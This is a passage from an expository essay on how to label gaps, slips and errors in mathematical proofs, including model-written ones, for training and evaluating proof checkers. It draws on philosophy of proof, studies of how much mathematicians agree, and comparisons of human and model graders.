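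Huang and Yang further divide justification gaps into major and minor. A major gap invalidates the proof if nobody can repair it. Minor gaps, they write, "may not even be well defined", because a reader could also see one as a concise argument. After long use of their checking model, they report that it sometimes flagged steps that were only slightly beyond trivial and that mathematicians would not regard as gaps. They did not measure how often.

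If they are right, the rule is unclear for minor gaps, because nothing in it decides between "gap" and "concise".

Labellers also have difficulty judging whether a gap is major, because that depends on whether it can be repaired, and people usually find that out by trying. Huang and Yang tell the checking model not to fill any gaps. This causes little trouble in their system, because the model that wrote the solution gets the list of faults and tries to fix them. A gap that remains after several rounds is probably serious. But labellers judge a finished solution and can't send it back to its writer, so they have to estimate how hard the repair would be.

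### Genuine gaps, acceptable elisions and local repairs

Barkallah and colleagues build that estimate into their categories. They have one language model rewrite a proof as a set of short, self-contained parts and then check each part. When the model finds a fault in a proof of a competition problem, it must assign the fault to exactly one of three classes:

- **Genuine gap.** A justification is missing, and a small amount of local work can't repair the gap. The step is not obviously true to an expert, and closing the gap would take a substantive new argument.
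- **Acceptable elision.** A justification is missing, but the step is correct, and it is either obvious to an expert reader or does not require explicit justification.
- **Local repair.** The step contains an incorrect justification, but it is correct, or a small amount of local work would make it so. Examples are fixing a sign, citing the right lemma and rewriting one short paragraph. The overall argument survives.

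An acceptable elision is roughly what this reference calls an acceptable omission. The checking model must still return the verdict "incorrect" for all three classes. A further call to the model then compares the complaints with the original solution and decides the final labels. The instructions for that call say to overlook "harmless terseness" and routine algebra, but don't specify a label for each class. Barkallah and colleagues also don't report how often each class occurred, so acceptable elisions could have been a few of the complaints or most of them.

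The next table applies both classifications to four steps. The first three are the expansion, the symmetry step, and the earlier claim about the primes n² + n + 41. The fourth is "There are infinitely many primes, so infinitely many of them leave remainder 1 when divided by 4." Its conclusion is true but doesn't follow, because the same reasoning would show that infinitely many primes leave remainder 2, when only the prime 2 does.

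| Step | Huang and Yang | Barkallah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion of the four brackets, without working | Minor gap, or only a concise argument | Acceptable elision |
| n² + n + 41 is prime for n from 0 to 39 | Justification gap | Acceptable elision for readers who recognize the formula, unclear for others |
| "By symmetry, ab + bc + ca is largest at a = b = c." | Critical error or justification gap | Local repair, or acceptable elision if the missing reason seems obvious |
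| Infinitely many primes leave remainder 1 | Critical error or justification gap | Genuine gap or local repair |

Many number theorists know the formula n² + n + 41 and would accept the claim on sight. Other readers would have to test forty numbers, the largest of them 1601. This takes more than a small amount of work but no new argument, so the omission isn't clearly a genuine gap. It counts as an acceptable elision only if the forty tests don't "require explicit justification", and the labellers disagree about whether they do.

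The symmetry step gives a bad reason for a true claim. Local repair seems the natural class, because the three-line argument above would replace the step. But an expert may see immediately that ab + bc + ca curves like a dome over the permitted values and so has only one maximum. She could read "by symmetry" as shorthand for this and label the step an acceptable elision.

Whether the step about primes is a genuine gap or needs only a local repair depends on the reader's knowledge. A student would have to find a proof, which makes it a genuine gap. A number theorist can fix it by citing Dirichlet's theorem, which guarantees infinitely many primes in any sequence such as 1, 5, 9, 13, … whose first term and common difference share no factor greater than 1. Citing the right lemma is one of the listed examples of a local repair.

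None of the three classes fits the false claim about a² + b² + c². Correcting the claim changes the answer from 3 to 9, so the correction is hardly a local repair. The nearest remaining class is genuine gap, but no argument could fill this gap because the claim is false. A count of genuine gaps would therefore mix false claims with true claims that lack a proof.

### Which expert?

Most of these judgements depend on a reader whom neither paper defines. Huang and Yang instruct the model that writes the solutions to include enough detail for an expert to verify the reasoning without filling in any gaps. The definition of an acceptable elision assumes an expert who fills in obvious gaps. These two experts would disagree about the expansion of the four brackets, although both can do the algebra.

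For research-level proofs, Barkallah and colleagues use different instructions that refer to more hypothetical readers, including a "careful reader" who can repair a small slip on the spot and an "expert referee" who would accept certain standard facts without a citation. The checking model may also fill gaps using standard knowledge "appropriate to the problem's level".

That last phrase gives labellers the most guidance. For an olympiad problem, it suggests the knowledge of a well-prepared contestant, whereas "expert" could mean a professor of number theory. Some cases are still unclear. Many contestants have heard of Dirichlet's theorem but couldn't prove it, and the phrase doesn't specify whether that is enough. PRM800K instead used a time limit, which depends on the labeller rather than an imaginary reader.

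### Gaps that mathematicians leave on purpose

A natural way to settle such cases is to ask what mathematicians accept from each other, and they accept many gaps. Philosophical work on the subject includes *Intentional gaps in mathematical proofs* (Fallis, 2003) and *Acceptable gaps in mathematical proofs* (Andersen, 2020). For the latter, Andersen interviewed mathematicians about how they referee papers. Andersen observes that mathematicians often leave gaps intentionally, and that refereeing limits the number of certain intentional gaps in published proofs.

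A gap in a proof doesn't by itself show that the writer overlooked something, and a rule that counted every gap as an error would reject a lot of respectable mathematics. But before a proof is published, a referee has usually had the chance to object to a missing argument. A model-written solution normally reaches the labeller without such a check, so she has less reason to assume that an omitted argument exists.

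The labeller also can't use the writer's intention as a criterion, because a writer who worked out the expansion without showing it produces the same line as one who guessed it. For a language model, it may not even be clear what leaving something out on purpose would mean. It is more practical to ask whether the intended reader could fill the gap, which labellers can at least try to judge.

### If every unproved step is an error

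On the strict view, any step that the solution doesn't prove is an error. Huang and Yang come close to this view by instructing checkers to accept a solution only if every step is rigorously justified. An unproved step can look the same whether its claim is true or false, as the two symmetry steps do. The strict view is attractive because a labeller can catch the false step without having to solve the problem.

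Nearly every proof leaves something out. In *Mathematical Rigor, Proof Gap and the Validity of Mathematical Inference*, Hamami considers a definition on which a proof has a gap wherever the writer has not given a formal derivation, in which every move applies an explicit rule of logic. Mathematicians hardly ever write proofs this way, so by this definition most proofs they regard as complete have gaps. In *Groundwork for a Fallibilist Account of Mathematics*, De Toffoli (2021) sketches a notion of proof that is tailored to human agents and can't be reduced to deduction from axioms. A standard for human readers has to take into account what they can follow.

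A defender of the strict view can reply that a labelling rule can work without requiring formal derivations. It could require each step to give a reason that is sufficient as written, so "expand the brackets" would pass and "by symmetry" would fail. This is probably the best version of the view, and it handles both symmetry steps correctly. But the rule still has to specify which reasons need no further argument, and that again depends on the reader.

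There is some evidence of the drawbacks of strictness when a language model does the checking. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) gave the same model several sets of instructions, including those of Huang and Yang and a general set adapted from ProcessBench, and took the majority verdict of five runs. One test used human-graded proofs from 2025 competitions. The other used solutions to 19 hard problems with whole-number answers, with the solutions chosen so that half reached the right answer.

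| Measure | General instructions | Huang and Yang |
|---|---|---|
| Share of correct proofs accepted | 99.9% | 87.1% |
| Share of accepted proofs that were correct | 18.3% | 57.6% |
| Share of right-answer solutions accepted | 74.9% | 15.5% |
| Share of accepted solutions with the right answer | 58.2% | 64.9% |

The strict instructions were worth using on the proofs. These figures imply that they let through roughly a seventh as many faulty proofs, while rejecting about one correct proof in eight. On the problems with numerical answers, they rejected about five out of six solutions that had the right answer, and the solutions they accepted were right only slightly more often than the 50% expected from picking at random.

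Some of those rejections were surely deserved, since Zheng and colleagues found errors in about half of the solutions that reached the right answer to their hardest problems. Nobody labelled the steps in this test, so it's unclear how many. Even so, the strict instructions seem to have made the model more sensitive to how fully a solution is argued than to whether its answer is correct.

Mahdavi and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained a model on human verdicts about proofs. With one set of instructions, the share of accepted proofs that were correct rose from 22.9% to 54.0%. On the numerical problems, the share of accepted solutions with the right answer rose only from 60.4% to 62.6%, while the share of right-answer solutions that the model accepted fell from 67.4% to 17.2%. The researchers suspect that the model got better at noticing problems such as missing justifications,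 but not at mathematics. This would be expected if the human verdicts depended partly on how fully a proof justifies its claims, and the numerical test only on whether the answer is right.

### If only false or irreparable steps are errors

On the lenient view, a step is wrong only if it is false or nobody could reasonably repair it. Barkallah and colleagues lean this way in their instructions for checking research-level proofs. Huang and Yang forbid the checking model to fill gaps, but Barkallah and colleagues tell it to try before it reports anything. It should report a fault only if the rest of the argument depends on a mistaken claim, or if the repair would take a substantive new idea, a nontrivial result or a definition that isn't available. A repair may not change what the proof assumes or concludes. Small gaps don't add up to an error, however many there are.

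This is closer to how mathematicians read each other's work, and it spares labellers from arguing about how much algebra a solution should show, but it has a weakness when taken literally. Hamami considers a second definition, on which a proof has a gap only where no formal derivation could be given. The prime number theorem, which describes how primes thin out among large numbers, has a formal proof that a computer has checked. On this definition, someone could therefore "prove" it without a gap by stating the axioms and then the theorem in a single line.

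A lenient rule about skipped justifications can still require proof of the main point of the problem. Barkallah and colleagues let the checking model accept standard background facts without proof only if they aren't the main thing the proof has to establish. Suppose a solution asserts without proof that infinitely many primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. The step is wrong if the problem was to prove this, but it may be acceptable if the solution to a different problem uses the fact in passing. The label depends on the problem, but the rule determines it in each case, so labellers who see the problem have no reason to disagree.

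That reply deals with the one-line proof but works less well for a long series of small omissions. If labellers judge each gap separately and accept every obvious one, a solution can skip twenty steps in a row and leave the reader to reconstruct most of the argument. A labeller may also accept the symmetry step because she can supply the three missing lines herself, and a model trained on her label is then rewarded for a guess that happened to be right.

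Most projects will want a definition between the two views. Hamami also considers one of this kind, under which a proof has a gap wherever nobody could *routinely* turn the inference into a formal derivation. He thinks this is probably closest to what defenders of formal rigor have in mind, but he can't find a precise meaning for "routinely". People who translate ordinary proofs into computer-checkable form almost never find the work routine. "Obvious to an expert" is similarly imprecise. Careful labellers can therefore disagree when they apply such a compromise, whereas the strict and lenient views, taken literally, give definite labels that few projects would want.

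Sometimes even the author can't tell whether a step is beyond repair. Barkallah and colleagues collected research papers whose authors had later reported an error. One author corrected a lemma after a colleague found a mistake in the calculations, and the main results did not change. Another reported that the proof of his Lemma 5 relied on a false relation between two sets. He wrote that this affected the main result and that "we do not know whether it is true." Strict and lenient labellers would both mark the false relation as an error, but a lenient labeller judging the main result separately would have to leave its label undecided.

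## How far mathematicians share a standard of rigor

A labelling rule that appeals to "an expert reader" assumes that mathematicians share a standard of rigor, meaning that they agree on how much of an argument a writer has to set out before they accept it. If that is true, the rule doesn't need to specify how much justification a step requires, because any competent mathematician could supply the answer. But if mathematicians have different standards, two experts can both follow the rule and still give the same step different labels.

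### Two explanations of agreement

Mathematicians have a reputation for agreeing about proofs far more than scholars in other fields agree about arguments. In *The Derivation-Indicator View of Mathematical Practice* (2004), Azzouni argues that they agree because an ordinary proof indicates a formal derivation, which can be checked mechanically. If he is right, a dispute about a proof should end once someone fills in enough of the missing steps.

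Rav argued in *Why Do We Prove Theorems?* (1999) that mathematicians check a proof by understanding its subject, and that formal derivations play little part. He later directly criticized Azzouni, who held a different view. *Epistemic Value of Proof* makes the related claim that formal correctness is secondary to what a proof is for. If checking a proof depends mainly on understanding, the standard of rigor can vary with what readers already know, and therefore with the period, the field and the audience.

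There is some historical evidence that mathematicians' standards of rigor vary. In the 1730s Euler found the sum of 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … by factoring an infinite series as though it were a polynomial. His answer, π²/6, is right, but a modern referee would want a justification for the factoring, and the general theorem that justifies it dates from the following century. The mathematician William Thurston described similar variation between fields. He wrote that each field has theorems and techniques that its members use without proof, and that some of these may have no written source.

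In *Rigour and Proof*, Tatton-Brown (2023) attributes mathematicians' agreement about rigor to how they learn to read and write valid proofs. If shared training is the cause, people with different training should agree less.

Azzouni and Rav could both be partly right, because a labeller who finds a justification gap has to judge both whether anybody can fill it and whether the writer should have filled it. A formal derivation helps answer only the first question.

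### Eight mathematicians and a skipped theorem

In an interview study, experts agreed on the first and split on the second. Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, asked eight research mathematicians to think aloud while judging up to eight arguments about whole numbers. He presented four as the work of students in an introductory proof course and four as submissions to a journal for a general mathematical audience. The table gives the verdicts on the six arguments that all eight read.

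| Argument | Valid | Invalid | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student argument that proves only some cases, with faulty algebra | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Student argument that assumes its conclusion | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Correct student proof by contradiction | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Student argument that skips a theorem | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Published proof about odd perfect numbers | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Argument that relies on a false claim about primes | 0 | 8 | 0 |

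All eight rejected the last argument, which is supposed to prove that infinitely many primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. It relies on the claim that every number with remainder 1 has a prime factor with remainder 1. The number 21 is a counterexample, since its prime factors, 3 and 7, both leave remainder 3. The one person who rejected the correct student proof objected to the awkward presentation of its first three lines. Those who couldn't decide about the published proof were unsure whether one claim in it was justified, although one of them called the proof "probably valid".

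The argument that skips a theorem is meant to show that if n² is divisible by 3, then n is too. It goes from n² = 3x to n · n = 3x, and then to the conclusion that 3 divides n. All eight mathematicians saw that the conclusion follows because 3 is prime and a prime that divides a product divides one of its factors, but this reason is missing from the argument. With 4 in place of 3, the same steps would lead to a false conclusion, because 4 divides 2² but not 2.

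The mathematicians still disagreed about whether the argument was a valid proof, because they didn't know which theorems the student was allowed to use. One rejected it, reasoning that the exercise would be silly if the class had already covered the theorem about primes, so the student couldn't rely on that theorem. Another called the argument correct and valid, but doubted that it would be enough for students who hadn't yet proved the theorem. A third declined to decide without knowing what the student had been taught. Weber thinks they found the task underspecified.

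The mathematicians disagreed because the rule was unclear. They agreed that the conclusion is true, that a known theorem justifies it, and that the student didn't cite the theorem. Their disagreement supports the view that standards depend on the audience. It isn't evidence against Azzouni, since they all knew how to complete the argument.

The proof's supposed author also mattered. Six of the eight said they would check a student's proof differently from a colleague's, generally expecting more justification from the student. Four said they would be quicker to assume a doubtful claim was wrong if a student had written it. One said he would never finish grading if he gave students the same benefit of the doubt as colleagues. A language model is neither a student nor a colleague, so one labeller may check its solution as they would check homework, and another as they would check a paper by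 a competent stranger.

Knowing the field can make a reader stricter or more lenient. An analyst said he trusted his intuition in analysis but checked every step logically in a field he didn't know. A combinatorialist said he would work through a proof much more carefully in his own area, and would probably just believe a published proof in an unfamiliar one. The study covered only eight people from one university, none of them specialists in number theory, so it can't show how common either habit is. But it does show that research experience alone doesn't ensure that two readers apply the same standard.

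### Surveys with larger samples

Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research-active mathematicians whether one purported proof in undergraduate calculus was valid. The mathematicians disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the proof, as one would expect if standards come from training. A labelling project that hired mostly applied mathematicians might therefore collect more lenient labels than one that hired mostly pure mathematicians, even with the same instructions.

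Those who judged the proof invalid were also more confident than those who judged it valid, perhaps because a reader who rejects a proof can usually point to a suspected fault, while a reader who accepts it has only failed to find one. If so, a project that settles disagreements by going with the more confident labeller will tend to choose the stricter label, whether or not the labelling rule supports it.

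Mathematicians' judgements of a single argument can't show how often they disagree, and a broader survey found more agreement. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians whether each of five arguments qualified as a proof. They disagreed about one that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer, but largely agreed about typical proofs that used standard methods. The participants regarded the two disputed arguments as atypical, knew that many colleagues might judge them differently, and thought the judgement depended on context.

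That last finding is encouraging for anyone writing a labelling rule, because mathematicians who know that a case is unusual can flag it. A labeller who assumes everyone shares her standard has no reason to. The finding also fits both philosophical accounts, since mathematicians show the agreement that Azzouni set out to explain when they judge typical proofs and the variation that Rav's view suggests when they judge unusual ones.

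Experts would probably agree about most steps in model-written solutions, because most use standard methods. Computer-assisted steps may become more common as models get access to tools. For example, a solution might claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for n from 0 to 39 and support this with the sentence "a short program confirms all forty cases." The claim is true and the program would be easy to write, but labellers could reasonably disagree about whether the solution has justified the claim.

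Experts can also agree that a proof is good and still describe its rigor differently. *As Thurston Says* describes a 2016 survey by Inglis and Aberdein in which 112 mathematicians rated how well twenty adjectives described a proof from a book of famously neat ones. Their answers fell into three groups, one of which rated the proof high on precision while the other two rated it low. Neither area of expertise nor career stage explained the pattern to a statistically significant degree. The survey measured impressions of quality rather than validity, so a low rating for precision doesn't mean that a mathematician rejected the proof. Still, rules that ask labellers to find steps that "lack sufficient rigor" need caution, because readers may not share an impression of rigor even when nobody has found a fault.

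### Referees of AI-written proofs

More recent evidence comes from proofs that AI systems wrote for research problems. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, gave four systems ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not yet published. Thirty specialists refereed the resulting 39 solutions, with two or three referees for each, and they didn't know which system had written which solution. There were four possible ratings:

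- **Essentially flawless:** any remaining disagreements are about style.
- **Minor revisions:** there are a few errors that someone could readily correct.
- **Major revisions:** a flaw in carrying out the strategy needs significant work.
- **Reject:** the strategy isn't clearly salvageable.

Even specialists judging work in their own field needed a written rule for borderline cases, and some asked the editors where the boundaries were. The editors told them to consider whether a mathematician with the relevant knowledge could fix a solution's mathematical error or gap. If a referee was so confident of this that nobody would need to review the correction, the solution required only minor revisions. The editors also said that a correct and comprehensible solution could not be rated lower than that, however bad its writing or citations.

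The editors combined the referees' recommendations into one decision per solution. They judged 5 solutions essentially flawless, asked for minor revisions to 12 and major revisions to 3, and rejected 19. Their summaries of the reports show some of what the referees disagreed about.

| Solution | How the ratings differed | What the referees agreed on |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 1, ProofCouncil | Essentially flawless or minor revisions | The mathematics is correct |
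| Problem 8, ProofCouncil | Major revisions or reject | A key claim is probably true, but proving it needs substantial work |
| Problem 10, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | All chose major revisions, but one considered it close to a rejection | The strategy is coherent, but the central lemmas lack proofs |

ProofCouncil, a system by a team based mainly at ETH Zürich, presents the key claim in its solution to Problem 8 as a fact from the literature. It cites two sources, but one proves only a special case and the other is irrelevant. The referees spent a long time on the claim and came up with some ideas for proving it, but they disagreed about whether that made the solution salvageable. The editors rejected it. The referees did not disagree about what was wrong with the mathematics in any of the three cases.

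Even among specialists, whether a proof seems to have a gap can depend on what the reader knows. One referee of a solution to Problem 2 found a step unclear, but it turned out to follow immediately from a formula in some linear algebra textbooks.

Specialists can also agree to reject a claim when nobody knows whether it is true. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to Problem 3 relies on a lemma that doesn't appear in the sources it cites. The referees noted that a slightly weaker version of the lemma would be a form of Csóka's conjecture, which is still open. Both rejected the solution without having to settle the conjecture.

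The referees' complaints about detail suggest that mathematicians expect more of it at some steps than at others. Abouzaid and colleagues report that the solutions often covered routine parts meticulously and glossed over the hardest ones, sometimes citing only "standard arguments". One solution even explained that (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1. The referees wanted less explanation of routine steps and more of difficult ones. A rule requiring equal detail throughout would therefore differ from their standard, even if every referee shared that standard.

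*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* later used these reports to build a test for automatic checkers, and kept only 16 of the 39 solutions. Barkallah and colleagues left out most of the other 23 for reasons other than disagreement among the referees. They dropped one of the four systems entirely because its proofs contained so many errors. From the rest, they kept a solution only if every referee thought it needed major revisions or every referee thought it was essentially flawless. This rule excluded even solutions that every referee thought needed minor revisions, as all three did for ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 3.

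Referees apparently agreed about which proofs failed and differed more about how good the successful ones were, though this is an inference from the counts. The dropped system was presumably Princeton's, which had nine of its ten solutions rejected. The editors rejected or asked for major revisions to 13 solutions by the other three systems, which matches the number of flawed proofs in the test. If these are the same 13, no referee gave any of them a passing rating. But only 3 of the 5 solutions that the editors judged essentially flawless are in the test, so at least one referee probably rated each of the other two lower.

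That agreement is impressive, but labellers working alone might not reach it. The referees met in person over two days and could ask each other mathematical questions, although their instructions were to ask only for clarification and to judge for themselves. The problems' authors had also suggested them as specialists in the relevant areas.

### How human experts and model judges differ

A language model that applied the experts' standard consistently could supply the missing rule more cheaply. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models' grades with those of human experts on solutions to 272 university-level problems. Five models, some of them also among the seven graders, had written the solutions. The 48 experts all had doctoral-level training and graded work in their own fields. Two experts graded each problem's solutions where possible, and a third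 settled any disagreements.

The experts scored each proof from 0 to 1, and 0.9 or more counted as a pass. The table compares the pass rates and shows how often each judge passed proofs that the experts had failed.

| Judge | Share of all proofs passed | Share passed among proofs the experts failed |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 67.7% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% |
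| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% |

DeepSeek-V3's pass rate is the closest to the experts', less than five points away, but it often passed different proofs. It failed 12.3% of the proofs that the experts passed. Out of 1,000 proofs, the experts would pass 677. DeepSeek-V3 would fail about 83 of those and pass about 128 of the 323 that the experts failed. They would disagree on about 211 proofs, which gives a kappa of about 0.50. These judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better.

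The experts graded more strictly than the models in some cases and more leniently in others. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's average score was 0.36 higher than the experts'. But in complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored proofs 0.14 and 0.15 lower than the experts did. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that the models penalized unstated steps in standard contour integrals (integrals along a path in the complex plane), while the experts accepted them. If so, a checker would have to learn which steps writers in each field can omit, because adjusting its overall strictness wouldn't be enough.

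The experts may also have applied a stricter standard than their instructions required. Their grading rule allowed implicit steps that a specialist would find trivial. The model judges used that rule and also a second one, which penalized the use of advanced theorems without derivation. Gonzalez and colleagues report that the experts routinely took off 0.5 to 0.75 when a central derivation relied loosely on advanced theorems, or when a proof assumed without justification that something was finite. The researchers see this as a natural insistence on rigor. Some of these penalties were surely right under either rule, because an unwarranted assumption can invalidate a proof. But an expert who penalized a correct use of an advanced theorem merely because students ought to avoid it would be applying their own standard instead of the grading rule.

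Changing the rule made little difference to GPT-5.2 Pro, whose scores correlated with the experts' at 0.69 under the first rule and 0.67 under the second. A new instruction may therefore change a model's standard less than the instruction's author expects.

One of the failures involves an assumption that a graph (a set of points joined by edges) is connected, meaning all in one piece. A graph drawn without crossings has a dual, made by putting a new point in every region, including the one outside, and drawing a new edge across each old one. The original points match the regions of the dual one to one exactly when the graph is connected. Two separate triangles, for example, have six points, but their dual has only five regions.

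In a problem about such duals, the models' solutions assumed the matching without addressing the requirement that the graph be connected. A labeller who remembers the two triangles will call this an error. Another might accept the step because the textbook she learned from discusses only connected graphs at that point. They can settle this by checking whether the problem assumes a connected graph. The omission is harmless if it does, but otherwise the solution contains a claim that is false for some graphs.

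### A dispute that experts have not settled

Expert judgement is least helpful when specialists can't agree on whether an inference is valid. The best-known recent example is the claimed proof of the abc conjecture that Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University released in 2012. The conjecture concerns whole numbers a, b and c that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. Roughly, it states that c is seldom much larger than the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 1 + 8 = 9, those primes are 2 and 3, so the product is 6, which is less than c, but such cases are unusual.

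In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki. They concluded that the argument for Corollary 3.12 had a gap that small changes couldn't repair. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood his theory by treating objects that it keeps distinct as identical. A journal run by his institute published the proof in 2021, but many number theorists still don't accept it. Aberdein (2023), in *Deep Disagreement in Mathematics*, uses the controversy to argue that mathematics can have disagreements that resist rational resolution.

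Corollary 3.12 resembles a contested step, since each side has seen the other's reasons. They disagree about whether an inference in the proof is valid. The rule itself doesn't seem to be unclear, because neither side claims that a proof may rely on an invalid inference. The case is awkward for Azzouni, whose account suggests that filling in the missing moves should settle a dispute. He could reply that the text doesn't point most readers to a derivation. A machine-checked proof might settle the matter, but someone would first have to write one that both sides accepted as faithful to the argument.

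The controversy is famous partly because such cases are rare. It concerns hundreds of pages of unfamiliar theory, whereas a step in a competition solution is usually short enough that someone can expand it or find a counterexample. Labellers who reach an impasse over such a step should suspect a missed fact or an unclear rule long before a disagreement of this kind.

### What agreement on proofs implies for steps

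Most of this evidence concerns whole proofs, and it doesn't carry over directly to step labels because referees can pass a proof that contains a false step. One of the two referees of ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 1 rated it essentially flawless despite describing an overview in the middle as "at best misleading and at worst simply a false description". The referee didn't consider the problem serious because the overview played no technical role in the proof. But if the overview is false and forms its own step, most labelling rules require a labeller to mark it wrong.

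Two referees can also reject a proof for different reasons. Barkallah and colleagues merged the referees' complaints about the 13 flawed proofs into a list of all 24 errors that any referee identified, recording who had raised each one. Referees could therefore agree that a proof failed while pointing to different places in it, and they would then give different answers on a test that asks for the first wrong step.

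An error is especially hard to locate when it is a missing assumption, because no line of the solution contains it. In the problem about dual graphs, one labeller might mark the step that introduces the dual without requiring a connected graph, while another might mark the step that first uses the matching between points and regions. The two could still agree completely about the mathematics and the verdict on the proof.

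Mathematicians can also agree on most steps but disagree about the whole proof. In the student argument that skips a theorem, they disputed only the fourth of five lines. Two mathematicians who disagreed about that line could still give the other four the same labels, and so agree on 80% of the steps. But only 11 of the 28 possible pairs among the eight mathematicians gave the whole argument the same verdict.

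Even when experts agree that a step is correct, they may have checked it in different ways. Weber counted 225 occasions on which a participant read a claim that could be judged. Participants accepted 122 of these claims immediately and without comment, rejected 20, and couldn't decide about 6. In the other 77 cases they were unsure at first but then persuaded themselves that the claim was justified. They did so by constructing a proper proof in only 15 of those cases, and by looking at examples in 19.

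One participant, for instance, had to judge the claim that 3ᵃ + 1 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 8 for every even a. He tried a = 2, got 10, and moved on. The claim is true, because 3² leaves remainder 1 and so does every power of 3². But he would have accepted a false claim just as easily if it held for a = 2. If two labellers mark a step correct after a check like this, their agreement shows only that the step looks plausible to experts, since neither has verified it.

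## Notational slips and unfamiliar methods

Steps with sound mathematics but faulty notation can look like errors, and so can steps that use a method the labeller has never seen. But labellers can't safely accept everything that looks like a typo, because some real errors differ from a true statement by a single symbol.

### A test for harmless slips

A line counts as a notational slip only if it has an obvious correction. To find out whether the slip is harmless, a labeller can write down the correction and check that every later step uses it. If a later step relies on what the writer literally wrote, the slip is an error.

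Suppose a solution finds the perimeter of a rectangle with sides 3 and 4 by writing

3 + 4 = 7 × 2 = 14

Read literally, "3 + 4 = 7 × 2 = 14" means that 3 + 4 equals 14. The writer has used the equals sign to mean "and then I work out", as many students do. The obvious correction is to write two equations, 3 + 4 = 7 and 7 × 2 = 14. If the solution ends with a perimeter of 14, the slip is harmless because the answer follows from the corrected equations. If the writer later treats 14 as the sum of the two sides and doubles it, the slip has become an error.

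A reused variable can be harmless or fatal. Suppose the problem is to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, and the solution begins "Let the numbers be 2k and 2k." This makes the two numbers equal, so the obvious correction is to call the second one 2j. The next step might be any of these:

| Next step | Does it use the corrected reading? |
|---|---|
| "Their sum is 2(k + j), so it is even." | Yes |
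| "Their sum is 4k, so it is a multiple of 4." | No, and the conclusion is false, since 2 + 4 = 6 |
| "Their sum is 2(k + k), so it is even." | Unclear |

In the last row, the writer may have meant two different numbers and used the same letter for both, or may have proved the claim only for equal numbers. The test counts this as an error because nothing in the solution shows that the writer used the corrected reading. This is harsh for a proof that needs only a change of letter, and a labeller whose rule forgives local repairs could reasonably accept the proof.

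For the third example, suppose a solution defines the natural numbers as 1, 2, 3, … and proves by induction that 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 for all of them. It checks n = 0, where both sides are 0, and shows that each case implies the next. The obvious correction is to let the induction start at 0. Adding n + 1 to both sides works for n = 0 too, so case 0 implies case 1, and the proof covers one more case than it needs to. But if the argument from each case to the next involved dividing by n, it could not get from 0 to 1, and the solution would have proved nothing about the natural numbers it defined.

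A similar slip appears in *Discover and Prove* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system built from language models for proving competition problems. One model wrote a solution to a problem about functions, then checked it and listed its faults. One was a base case of n = 0 in a proof that had earlier started the natural numbers at 1. The model called this a "Minor Justification Gap" that did not affect the overall argument. Its instructions had only two categories, critical errors and justification gaps, so it had no better category for an indexing mistake.

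A real error can look like a slip, as in the *ProcessBench* solution about cos 568°. The solution states the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which becomes true if 180° is changed to 360°, or if a minus sign is added to give cos θ = −cos(180° − θ). Either correction leads to the answer 152. But the solution uses the identity as written and gets 28, so Zheng and colleagues were right to record an error.

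The size of a mistake is a poor guide to whether it matters. When Liu and colleagues turned off the system's self-checking, they attributed failures on 9 of 70 olympiad problems to minor errors in arithmetic or computation.

A correct final answer isn't enough to pass the test either. In one physics solution that Yeadon and colleagues collected, a model had to count how many values in a certain set lie below 14. It wrongly inferred that two of the values were exactly equal, when they are about 11.79 and 11.85. Both are below 14, so the count was right, but the false claim was part of the argument for the answer, and correcting it would mean replacing that argument.

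The test works only if the labeller can read ahead. In the first phase of PRM800K, labellers often could not, because they chose among alternative next steps while the solution was still being built. A process reward model can't read ahead either, so it scores "Let the numbers be 2k and 2k" the same way whatever comes next. If labellers mark this line correct in one solution and wrong in another, the model gets contradictory examples. Labellers can avoid this by accepting the line and marking the first later step that relies on the wrong reading, but not if they are required to mark the first false statement.

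### Why labellers still disagree about harmless slips

Two labellers can apply the test and agree that a slip is harmless, but label the step differently because the line as written is false. Their labelling rule may count every false statement as an error, even if nothing depends on it. The table shows how several rules apply to 3 + 4 = 7 × 2 = 14 when the rest of the solution is sound.

| Rule | Relevant wording | Result |
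|---|---|---|
| Yeadon and colleagues | An incorrect equation is an error | wrong |
| DeepMind | A major mistake is a step where "the information expressed is incorrect" | Wrong if read literally, correct if read as intended |
| Liu and colleagues | A calculation error such as 2 + 3 = 6 is critical | Critical error if read literally |
| PRM800K | A step that states something wrong is Bad, but labellers should focus on substance | Depends on which instruction takes priority |

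The rule for the physics solutions counts a false equation as an error, but doesn't count an omitted proof as one by itself. A labeller who follows it has to reject the perimeter calculation and accept a plausible claim that has no proof. Most mathematicians would probably consider the missing proof more serious. But the rule leaves labellers little room to disagree about whether an equation is incorrect.

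Grading rules for whole proofs are often more forgiving. *How to Use the Grading Tool*, a guide from the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT for people who grade AI-written proofs, allows a proof to count as correct despite typos, small oversights, small computational mistakes or missed edge cases, if they are easy to fix. The proof must be good enough to earn at least 5 points out of 7. A step label doesn't allow partial credit, so a labeller has to either ignore the slip or fail the step.

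The choice between strict and lenient rules can affect a large share of the errors in solutions that reach the right answer. Yeadon and colleagues found 24 such solutions with a false step, and sorted them by the role the false claim played:

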